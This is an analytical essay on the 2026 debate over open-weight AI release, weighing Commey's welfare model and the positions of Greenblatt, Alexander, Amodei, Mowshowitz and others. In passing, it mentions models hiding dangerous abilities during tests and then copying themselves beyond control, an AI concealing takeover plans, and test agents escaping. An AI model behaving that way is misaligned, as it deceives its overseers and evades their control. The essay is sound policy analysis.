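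With those rates, if the developer withholds the model, adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of getting a substitute within a year and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Whenever adversaries have the higher rate, withholding the model means that, on average, they have the capability for longer than defenders do. When defenders have the higher rate, release mainly helps adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, with adversaries at 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly the full benefit of any release.

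Welfare in the model is the yearly benefit of a policy minus the yearly harm, added up over time with later years counting for less, minus a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse. A simplified version gives a threshold for choosing between controlled access and immediate open release. When adversaries have no other source, control denies them the model. The faster they can find a substitute, the less control denies them, while many defenders still go without. There may therefore be an acquisition rate below which control is better and above which release is better:

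λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ), where θ = −ρΨ(0) / (αq)

Here λ* is the threshold rate and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how quickly later years lose importance. Ψ(0) is the welfare of release minus the welfare of control if adversaries could never get a substitute, so it is negative if control would be better in that case. q is the capability the model gives adversaries, and α is the harm they do with each unit of it. So αq/ρ is the total discounted harm adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day, and θ is control's advantage as a fraction of that harm.

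With Commey's baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, a θ of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. A θ of 0.9 gives a threshold of 3.15, so release is better only if they would find one in less than four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunists would do great damage or the irreversible losses are large, control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. If θ is zero or less, the other benefits of openness are large enough that release is better even when adversaries have no other source.

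A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At baseline rates, a typical defender with a 1.72-year window has about a 72 per cent chance of finishing in time. At the same rates, the chance would be about 9 per cent with the two weeks that Z.ai gave selected partners before publishing GLM-5.3. These rates are illustrative, so the 9 per cent figure is better evidence that two weeks is short than of what the partners achieved.

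### Which policy wins

In the full version of the model, harm grows faster than the gap between adversaries' and defenders' capabilities. Welfare is in arbitrary units, and only the differences between policies are meaningful. Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs and recorded which policy came out best for each.

| Policy | Baseline welfare | Combinations in which it is best |
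|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The policy that wins at the baseline differs from the one that wins most often. The gap between the top two is small, and Commey warns against reading the 1.72-year window as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows. The percentages depend on which ranges of values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 7.7 per cent of the combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights won 33.4 per cent.

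How the winner changes with the inputs is more informative. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3 per cent in the quarter with the slowest adversaries to 12.9 per cent in the quarter with the fastest. It falls by about as much, from 25.8 to 12.7 per cent, as the tail cost of controlled systems rises. The tail cost is the expected one-time loss if a closed provider fails badly, for instance because attackers compromise it or a government captures it.

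The largest fall comes from raising the assumed benefits of openness. Commey multiplies each other policy's extra benefits over controlled access by a single number, the benefit scale. Controlled access drops from 31.5 per cent of wins in the lowest quarter of that scale to 6.5 per cent in the highest. Readers who put little value on privacy, competition and local control will therefore tend to find controlled access more attractive than readers who value them highly, even if they agree completely about attackers.

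Safeguarded open weights do well in Commey's analysis because of safeguards that people can remove. Commey assumes that sophisticated users remove them, but that at baseline they still deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13 per cent. Deterrence could be much lower in practice if opportunists can easily find a copy with the safeguards already removed. A safeguarded release would then perform much like a minimally restricted one, which does worst at baseline.

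### Facts and value judgements in the inputs

Some of the model's inputs are facts that better records could establish, some depend on what a person cares about, and several involve both.

| Input | Baseline value | What kind of question it is |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition rates of adversaries and defenders | 0.95 and 0.70 a year | Fact: when each group can really use a substitute |
| Speed at which selected defenders deploy protection | 2.5 a year | Fact |
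| Deterrence and friction of safeguards | 62% and 13% | Fact: testers could measure both |
| Opportunistic misuse | 0.62 | Mixed: the number of attacks is a fact, how much each counts is a judgement |
| Irreversible loss from open release | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without | Mixed: a probability and a judgement of how bad the loss would be |
| Tail cost of controlled systems | 0 | Mixed, for the same reason |
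| Yearly benefits of each policy | 0.08 to 0.40 | Mixed: someone must decide what privacy or competition is worth |
| Discount rate | 0.35 a year | Mostly a value judgement |

Commey lists six factual inputs to this comparison that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated actors need to get a substitute, how long defenders need to get one, how many attackers would be enabled only by easy public release, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. AISI's estimate of the lag does not supply these figures, because it measures when a comparable model appears, not when defenders can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3, for example, so a small hospital may be unable to use it even though anyone can download it.

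Another difficulty is that Commey treats the two groups' waiting times as independent. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that assuming independence rules out such common shocks, though in 2026 they were among the most important ways for either group to get a substitute.

The discount rate matters especially for anyone worried about permanent outcomes. At 0.35 a year, a harm ten years away counts for about 3 per cent of what it would today, and a constant harm that lasted forever would count for less than three years of it. That rate may suit a model that will be obsolete within a few years. But the case for ranking dictatorship with extinction rests on how long a dictatorship could last, and this rate gives very little weight to the later years. Commey kept the rate fixed in every run, so the 2,048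 combinations do not show how much the results depend on it.

The weights also depend on who weighs the risks. Commey ranks policies for society as a whole, but a company keeps its profits and bears only part of the harm. A company selling access to a closed model may prefer more restriction than is good for society, and one that gains customers or reputation from an open model may prefer too little.

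### How concentration enters the model

Power concentration affects the results through only two terms, the yearly benefit and the tail cost of controlled access. Together they have to cover surveillance, censorship, unfair refusals of service, sudden withdrawal and political capture. Commey calls them "unobserved composites" and sets the tail cost to zero in the baseline, so the baseline ranking includes no expected one-time loss from a provider or government gaining too much power.

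A tail cost of about 0.1 for that loss would erase the lead that Commey's figures give a 1.72-year defender-first window over immediate safeguarded release, though a shorter window might still come out ahead. That cost is roughly a quarter of the one Commey assigns to safeguarded release for its irreversible losses. With a tail cost of 0.5, controlled access would do slightly worse than even minimally restricted weights.

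The tail cost, though, should include only the part of the expected harm from an AI-enabled dictatorship that releasing the weights would prevent. Commey applies this cost in full to controlled access, in part to the defender-first window and not at all to open release, so including a harm there implies that publishing the weights would remove it completely. But a head of government with an automated army would be about as dangerous after the release as before it.

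## The case made by safety researchers who tolerate open releases

Fear of concentrated power plays a smaller part in the case for tolerating open releases than a reader of the July letter would expect. Few of the safety researchers who tolerate releases near the frontier think open release is safe. Some worry most about an AI takeover and judge open weights by whether they make one less likely. Others expect a campaign against open weights to fail, or think there will be time to act once the harm is visible.

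### The cost Greenblatt accepts

Ryan Greenblatt published *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* in June 2025, shortly after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought other companies had such models or soon would. He estimated that publishing the weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average. In most years the models would cause no deaths, and the average comes mainly from a small chance of a very lethal pandemic. Covid killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

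Multiplying those two figures gives only 30,000 deaths a year. Most of the other 70,000 has to come from pandemics worse than Covid. Greenblatt points out that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme cases account for much of the average. For example, if nine in ten of the extra pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million, and a 0.1-point increase would cause 97,000 deaths a year. He also notes that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. Someone who doubts that an amateur could cause anything worse than Covid should cut the estimate to about a third, and someone who thinks a billion deaths is a serious possibility should raise it.

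One reader thought the estimate of 0.1 points was too low. Another thought it was too high, because the security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest to collect ideas for cheap and devastating terrorist attacks, and real terrorists do not carry them out. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk a good deal. But his estimate assumes only a few slightly competent attempts, and he did not think anyone could be confident that there would be none.

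Greenblatt's figure comes from comparing open release with a world in which closed models have strong safeguards against helping with bioweapons. In June 2025, however, three leading closed models that beat expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge were on sale without such safeguards. If an amateur could already get the same help from one of them, an open release added less risk.

Greenblatt then asks whether the ordinary benefits of open weights could outweigh the deaths. If a life is valued at 1 million to 10 million dollars, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. To make up for that, open release would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would if they stayed closed. He doubts it would, and concludes that if nothing else were at stake, releasing such models would do more harm than good.

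### How much release would have to gain

Greenblatt tolerates open releases because he expects larger dangers later, from AI systems able to do all human intellectual work. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. Even 100,000 deaths a year from open releases is small by comparison, and he thinks open models probably reduce the larger risks by enough to outweigh those deaths. He does not estimate the size of the reduction, which he says depends on "tricky quantitative questions".

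Greenblatt's figures allow a break-even calculation, though he did not make it. If the dangerous open models cause 100,000 expected deaths a year for three years, before better defences or newer models change that rate, the total is 300,000 deaths, or about 0.004 per cent of eight billion people. Release would therefore save as many lives as it took if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.004 percentage points, or about one part in 5,000 of Greenblatt's 20 per cent. The calculation counts only people alive now and counts each of them equally, so anyone who also values future generations would need a smaller cut.

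No one can measure a change of 0.004 points in the chance of extinction, and an increase of that size would double the harm from open release, just as a decrease would offset it. So although the low threshold can make Greenblatt's conclusion look almost unavoidable, the argument depends on whether open release makes a takeover more or less likely on balance, and hardly at all on the number of pandemic deaths.

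Open release might make loss of control more likely. Greenblatt says open models could help researchers outside the big companies make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad, though he also speculates that lower profits at those companies might slow progress. One reader worried that a model could hide dangerous abilities during its developer's tests, then copy itself between machines beyond anyone's control once published. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release worsens loss of control, but that is not evidence of the benefit Greenblatt's argument depends on.

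### Whether open models help safety research

Greenblatt expects most of the benefit of open weights to come from safety research outside the AI companies. Researchers who have a model's weights can retrain it as they like, work with a version that does not refuse requests, and study its internal activity as it produces an answer. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do and how dangerous it might be, which would help against other large risks, such as a coup by people using AI. This is the only point where concentrated power enters his argument, so it offers little support to readers who favor open weights mainly to prevent dictatorship.

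Some commenters doubted that open releases help safety research much. One found hardly any safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, V3 and R1, because researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion weights. In that case developers could publish small models for research and keep the largest ones closed, with little harm to safety. Small models would also become useful to bioterrorists later than large ones, and removing biology from their training data would drive away fewer customers. Others replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion weights, which could come close to the frontier, and would use bigger ones as tools improved. One of them thought there was a substantial chance that further open models would make almost no difference and some chance that they would be very important.

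The doubt applies even more to the models at issue in 2026, since few university groups can spare the hardware that Kimi K3 needs. Safety researchers could rent access to K3 from a hosting company, but they usually couldn't retrain the model or study its internals, which is what makes weights valuable for research.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the benefit of open release would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. He would probably not accept the loss of life if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks competently. Supervised access for outside researchers, which Asawa and Gonzalez propose, would therefore remove much of his reason for tolerating open release.

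The risks of open release can also be reduced. Greenblatt thinks that filtering virology out of the training data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the bioweapons risk to a half or a third, even though terrorists could retrain the model on the missing material. He expects more from controls on companies that make DNA to order. If they screened every order and checked every customer, most of the risk from amateurs might disappear, though this would do less against AI that could help invent new weapons. Filtering would leave the model nearly as useful for safety research, so developers have little excuse for publishing a capable model without it. Greenblatt says it would be unacceptable for companies to release such models without testing them properly and making serious efforts to reduce the danger.

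### Toleration without advocacy

Greenblatt will not campaign for open release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thinks safety researchers have better things to campaign for. He also thinks a company that published a model likely to be this dangerous would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

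Greenblatt also advises people who fear a takeover not to campaign against release. By their own standards, release probably does more good than harm, and fighting the many supporters of open models would have serious drawbacks. Some people would oppose releases early, while they are still fairly harmless, to set a precedent. Greenblatt is not persuaded, because this would mean a large political fight over a demand the campaigners only half believe in.

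If a company had pledged not to publish models above a certain level of danger, Greenblatt would still want critics to hold it to the pledge, even though he thinks the release might be beneficial. He would accept a change of policy if the company argued for it openly and admitted the drawbacks. These views are consistent if what matters most is whether outsiders can trust an AI company's word when larger risks arrive later.

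He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is a little less confident that this is true of models that greatly speed up research into new biological weapons. He also thinks a release would be bad if it revealed major secret advances in how to build AI, unless the main rivals already knew of them. But he might come to favour publishing very capable models if researchers had largely worked out how to make AI do what people intend, depending on the danger from biological weapons at that point.

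### Waiting for the first incident

Scott Alexander reaches a similar policy with almost no arithmetic. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the political system resists preparing for disasters and overreacts once they happen, as it did with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with Covid. He thinks safety advocates should use their limited influence on prevention only where waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a "foreshock", would be too late.

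A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because an AI planning one would hide its intentions until it could win, and preparing for it may take years of research. Alexander does not think open weights add much to this danger. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists are not undoing a solution the big companies already have. If the companies do solve it, their models will have about six months to warn people and prepare defences before open models catch up.

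Criminals using open models to hack might do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander expects that governments would then panic and ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He makes much the same argument about bioterrorism. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median death toll is zero, and the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread from person to person in a way that would let an attack grow. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring on a ban.

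Alexander himself raises the strongest objection to his argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly. For illustration, if AI doubled the deadliness of attacks every two months, that interval would last about 18 months. At a hypothetical average of one AI-assisted attempt a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 22 per cent. At one every five years, it would be 74 per cent. Alexander replies that AI should make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get the public's attention.

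The reply helps only if people can tell that AI was involved. An attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no record with a developer, so the first deadly mailing might look like any other. Past attackers' incompetence is also an uncertain guide to future attacks. Guardrails disproportionately stop unskilled people like those whose failures Alexander lists, and the forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that open models do little to stop them.

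Another difficulty is that a ban after the first disaster would stop the next model but leave the one that helped cause it in circulation. Alexander's strategy can survive this if each model is only a little more dangerous than the last, and if people who hold the weights cannot make the model much better. He thinks they cannot. In a note to his essay, he recalls opposing OpenAI's plan in 2016 to publish its work, when he and others assumed that anyone with the algorithms could build a leading AI laboratory. Progress turned out to require enormous computing power. The strategy is still vulnerable to a large jump between releases. On one test, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed model's April result, though Kimi K3 had been far behind only weeks earlier.

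Events in October 2026 partly tested Alexander's prediction. So many critical software flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become public in April. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected a costly overhaul of how the industry maintains software.

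The day before, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #192* that well-meaning hackers and red teamers, who attack systems to test them, had carried out most of the important break-ins. No major damage had followed, but Mowshowitz expected that luck to run out. Experts at Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, showing what a less friendly attacker might do. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get victims to the page, so finding the flaw is only one step in an attack.

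These events support Alexander's expectation that harm from hacking will come in stages that defenders can respond to. They provide less evidence about his prediction of a political backlash. In late November people were still arguing over whether to ban open models, and it was unclear how many of the October attacks had relied on them. If the early incidents are damaging but ambiguous, governments may neither ban the models nor prepare for worse.

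Some preparation is possible without the political fight Alexander wants to avoid. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, observes that AI developers and government testing institutes already treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, and tries to identify in advance the mistakes that could lead to one. Alexander has no objection to good policies that happen to hinder open models, as long as their supporters are honest about this side effect.

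He also thinks openness could limit companies' power over people. Owning a model could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs" who use AI on a company's terms. He thinks there are other ways to keep that independence, though fewer and harder ones, and he would be shocked if open weights lasted. But he expects little downside to finding out, so he thinks their supporters deserve the chance to try.

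Some permissive writers go further and count early incidents as a benefit of openness. Criminals try out whatever they can download, so the world learns what a published model can do while that model is still fairly weak. A closed model's worst abilities may stay hidden because its safeguards hold and no one has given it a bad enough instruction. On this view, the escape of OpenAI's test agents in the summer was more alarming than anything done with open weights. The argument holds only if open models are close enough to the frontier for the warning to come in time. It also depends on strangers being harmed so that everyone else can learn, which helps explain why people who find it convincing do not usually campaign on it.

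### A delay before the weights come out

Other permissive researchers care mostly about timing. They would like open models to trail the frontier by a year or two, long enough for people to discover the main dangers of a new capability and prepare for them. Open models lagged by about that much a few years ago, so this group could be content with the situation then. Lambert made a similar point in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, calling a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it allows people to monitor new capabilities while open AI continues to thrive.

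AISI's estimate for hacking, four to seven months, overlaps only the low end of Lambert's range. One proposal borrows from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits a set time before publishing it. If open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones, the law would require a similar waiting period. Developers would first offer a new model through a service they control, so that defenders could build it into their protections, and publish the weights when the period ended. The period's length would be fixed in advance, because bureaucracy or lobbying could turn an open-ended review into a permanent ban.

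Thinking Machines, an American AI company that trains its own models, favours openness because it fears that the skill of training and deploying models will otherwise become concentrated in a few laboratories. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a plan for staged releases and help for defenders. Moonshot and Z.ai have already tried something like this voluntarily, though for no more than two weeks. On Commey's illustrative figures, few defenders could finish their protections in that time, so a useful period would have to last many months.

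A law delaying open releases would also be hard to enforce against the developers who matter most. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. The American government could require American companies to delay releases, and might stop American hosts from offering a Chinese model early, but it could not prevent a Chinese developer such as Z.ai from publishing the weights. If only American developers had to wait, users who wanted the newest open model would turn to Chinese ones even more than they do now.

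The fixed length of the delay has a drawback as well. If testers found in the last week that a model could help design a pandemic virus, the developer could still publish it on schedule unless the law contained an exception, and an exception would bring back the discretion that the fixed period was meant to remove. Delay also helps less with biology than with software, because biological defences take much longer to build. Some who favour the idea worry less about terrorists than about a state like North Korea gaining the means to kill billions, but such a state can wait until the period is over.

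### Frontier laboratories first

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), posted on the LessWrong forum on 24 November 2026, argues that safety advocates should focus on recursive self-improvement rather than open models. It describes this as the greatest danger: AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, until one is too intelligent for anyone to contain. According to danielms, today's open models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work for long enough on their own. Smaller laboratories could not use them to do it either, because AI research takes vast amounts of computing power. The leading companies' unreleased models are far ahead, and the gap is probably widening.

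In danielms's view, governments should therefore stop development at the frontier. The companies will not restrain themselves, so "someone with a big stick" has to threaten them. The post cites the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development. None of this requires banning open models, which danielms regards as a separate matter.

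danielms declares an interest at the top of the post, as an employee of a company that serves open-weight models. Such a company would gain if governments halted its closed competitors and left open models alone. The main factual claim does not depend on the writer's word, however. For the widening gap, the post cites METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

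The claim of a widening gap seems to contradict AISI, which found open models catching up on hacking. But AISI compared models that outsiders could test, while danielms is writing about the companies' internal systems and their skill at AI research, so both could be right. METR's finding also matters for Greenblatt's argument. If closed models already speed up AI research by roughly the amount at which he would oppose open release, and open models continue to trail by months, open models might reach that point soon. His 2025 case for tolerating open releases would then no longer hold by his own standard.

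Open release could still be harmful even if danielms is right about the most urgent danger. A government can regulate more than one thing, and a pandemic would be just as deadly even if a takeover would be worse. The argument works better as advice about where a small movement should spend its effort, and danielms, Greenblatt and Alexander largely agree on that point.

The proposed pause would also make the question of open weights harder to avoid. Open models lag behind closed ones because the leading companies keep improving theirs. If those companies all stopped at a set limit and open developers continued up to it, open models would match the best closed ones within a few months, provided their developers could afford the computing power. Anyone drafting a treaty or law that limits capability would therefore have to decide whether people could publish the weights of a model at that limit.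 Such a model would be the most dangerous one available, and defenders would no longer have a better one.

### Casper's mixed verdict

Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not fully belong to either camp. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk subtitled "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable", Casper (2025) said that the main benefits of open models include spreading power and influence and making possible a great deal of safety research, which Greenblatt also emphasises. Casper told the audience that it was hard to overstate how beneficial this was, or how necessary it might be to any good future with AI.

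Casper is just as definite about the harm, some of which has already happened. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse online, found that offenders prefer open models for making abuse images because they can run them offline, where no one moderates the output. Because people are already being harmed by the same openness that brings the benefits, any argument that treats the harm from open weights as a future risk has a problem.

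Casper assumes that open models will keep coming and tries to make them safer. According to the talk, removing hazardous biology from the training data made a model about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as earlier methods had. Those earlier methods, applied after the main training, typically fail after a few dozen rounds of adversarial retraining, or a couple of hundred at best, so the tenfold improvement is large but starts from a low base. Casper called the result a proof of concept because filtering very large collections of text accurately is difficult.

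Casper also wants developers to test their models as an attacker would, by altering the weights and measuring what the model can then do, and to find ways to trace a modified model back to its source. Casper and colleagues turned these suggestions into a research agenda. Their review of popular open models found little consistent reporting of developers' safety measures. Without such reports, researchers cannot link a developer's choices to later harm, so it is hard to learn even from the small incidents that Alexander is counting on.

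Another idea in the talk is split deployment, in which a developer publishes most of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. Outsiders could study and adapt much of the model, while the developer could still refuse service to anyone misusing it. Casper notes that researchers have yet to make this secure, efficient and competitive with ordinary releases. The power to refuse service would also leave the developer with much of the control over users that open weights are supposed to remove.

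## The case made by safety researchers who want limits

Dario Amodei, the most prominent supporter of limits on open models, fears concentrated power more than misuse. He is concerned with the power of authoritarian governments, above all China's, and thinks open weights have little to do with it. Other researchers who want limits focus on the release itself, arguing that nobody can make a sufficiently capable open model safe, or that publishing one would eventually reduce people's freedom more than withholding it would.

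### An autocracy with the strongest AI

In the statement Anthropic posted on 27 July 2026, Amodei ranks two "nightmare scenarios". In the first, his primary concern, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. In the second, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models themselves are badly aligned. Open weights affect only the second. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and its security ministry, for surveillance.

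For the first scenario, Amodei argues from the scaling laws that whoever has the most computing power will have the strongest AI. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so he argues that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones. He therefore wants Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Those measures would leave a gap, because distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, though not past them. He wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation, whether or not the companies doing it publish their weights.

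The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* replies that chip controls cannot do this much. China and Russia already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. The controls may also have pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, since DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as the top American models in 2025 after training on a fraction of the chips. The argument is strong on repression, because police can monitor citizens with a model that is a year out of date. It is weaker on military superiority, which depends on being ahead, and no Chinese model has clearly taken the overall lead.

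Keeping China behind would also leave a few American companies and the US government ahead. By nonplus's estimates, the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power are the one Amodei fears and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. The July statement includes no measures to stop an American government from misusing the lead that chip controls would protect.

### Mandatory testing

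Amodei's third measure would require developers to test all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether the weights are open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He made a similar proposal in June that also covered the automation of AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic proposed at the time that the government be able to block any frontier model that failed independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

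Amodei is therefore accurate when he denies wanting to ban open models as a category, but his rule could stop particular releases. It would probably stop open models more often than closed ones. Attackers can strip an open model's safeguards, so a realistic test has to measure what the model does without them, whereas testers can judge a closed model with its safeguards in place. The same model could then pass as a closed service and fail as a download. Amodei says testing should show whether open models are riskier, without anyone deciding in advance. Modular training might let more open models pass.

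American regulators cannot make a Chinese company submit to testing. David Sacks concluded from K3's success that the United States would be creating approval requirements that Beijing would never follow. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks the Party might agree, at least for biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would hurt China too.

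There is a little evidence for this hope. In the week of K3's launch, President Xi Jinping gave a speech backing open source in which he also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. A hotline would be a much smaller step than an agreement to hold back a Chinese company's model because it failed a test.

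### Why biology worries Amodei most

Biology is Amodei's main example of a field where wide access could help attackers more than defenders. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production.

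People who think laboratory skill is the real obstacle will reject the first step of Amodei's argument, though AISI's results on troubleshooting have made that harder to do. A better reply is that defences such as DNA screening could be in place before anyone publishes the model. The argument would then support only a delay, though perhaps one of several years.

Amodei wants rigorous testing to answer such questions, but it can answer only some of them. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but not how long a country would take to vaccinate its people. That gap matters because slow defence is the main reason to treat biology differently from hacking.

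### The charge of self-interest

Two days after Amodei's statement, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic on the technology site Techdirt of opposing a ban on open models while trying to ban everything that makes them good. Masnick also pointed out that the company had never released an open-weight model. The accusation has some force, because fewer chips and less distillation would probably weaken the Chinese open models that compete with Anthropic on price.

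Amodei answers that he opposes the ban then under discussion on American businesses using Chinese open models, which is the measure that would protect American AI companies from competition. The ban would also do nothing for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He adds that he has held his positions for years. Opposing a rule that would have helped his company is some evidence of sincerity, although he risked little by doing so on 27 July, when most of the industry had already come out against it. Mandatory testing would also burden Anthropic's own models.

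His motives matter less than they seem to, because people outside the company can check most of the argument. Independent researchers can gather evidence on whether chip controls slow Chinese developers and whether a given model helps novices make a virus. Readers have more reason to be cautious about claims for which Anthropic is the main source, including some about distillation.

### Mowshowitz's dilemma

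Zvi Mowshowitz, who has no model to sell, wants tighter limits than Amodei does. He objects to what supporters of open models ask of legislators. In late July, members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal rules on safety plans and incident reports, an emergency power to shut models down, and licensing for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The first critic Mowshowitz saw conceded that the bill would not end open models, but condemned it because a regulator could later change the thresholds.

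Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that critics of this kind want a law that both lets anyone publish any model, whatever officials decide, and deals with catastrophic risks. He considers these aims incompatible, writing "Pick at most one, sir." If a model could help someone kill millions, a law that can never stop its publication cannot keep it from people who would use it that way.

A second bill from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Nobody can do this once weights are published, so the bill covers only models that a company hosts. Mowshowitz still supports it as a narrow and sensible rule. But the legislators' choice to allow open weights would leave the public unprotected against an open model as dangerous as the closed ones the bill covers.

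The dilemma exists only if restricting release is the only way to stop a catastrophe. A government could let people publish anything and still reduce the danger by screening DNA orders and helping hospitals repair their software. Mowshowitz thinks that hardening society against the few threats people can name will fail once AI is capable enough. In December, after American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to stronger encryption, he warned in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that AI will gain abilities nobody thought of in advance, and that some could be terrifying if American closed models did not have a large lead. That is a good reason to distrust any fixed list of defences. But if only a few companies could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on, they would also hold an alarming amount of power.

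The dilemma also depends on treating prevention as all or nothing. A law that never blocks a release might still cut the chance of a disaster by a third, which would be worth having. Mowshowitz shows that no law can guarantee both that officials will never interfere with a release and that a release will never lead to catastrophe.

### Whether a threshold escapes it

Mowshowitz accepts that someone can expect extremely powerful AI and still support open models up to a threshold. A threshold rule would still let officials stop some releases, so it doesn't avoid the dilemma, but it would leave most developers alone. A university that publishes a small translation model, for example, would never deal with the regulator.

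The threshold for restricting open models can be relative or absolute. Under a relative rule, a developer might be allowed to publish any model at least a year behind the best closed one. That gives defenders time, but the permitted danger grows as the frontier advances. If closed models could design a pandemic virus in 2028, the rule would allow open ones to do so in 2029. An absolute rule would name a capability, such as designing that virus, and forbid any open model that has it. This keeps the permitted danger fixed, but the rule would apply to more developers as training gets cheaper.

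Either rule also has to allow for changes people make to a model after its release. A model that passes its test may cross the threshold months later, once someone has fine-tuned it or given it better tools. Regulators would therefore need a margin of safety, and developers would complain that it ruled out harmless models. Some researchers ask only that every developer of near-frontier open models announce in advance the point at which it will stop publishing model weights, so that general enthusiasm for openness does not lead it to continue past that point.

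Mowshowitz also argues that withholding the weights of models that can do great harm would leave everyone freer. If companies published the weights and users removed the safeguards, then after a serious attack, governments that wanted to stay in control would have to watch everyone who could run such a model. That would mean some mass surveillance at best and an authoritarian state at worst. If he is right, people who fear concentrated power also have a reason to support limits.

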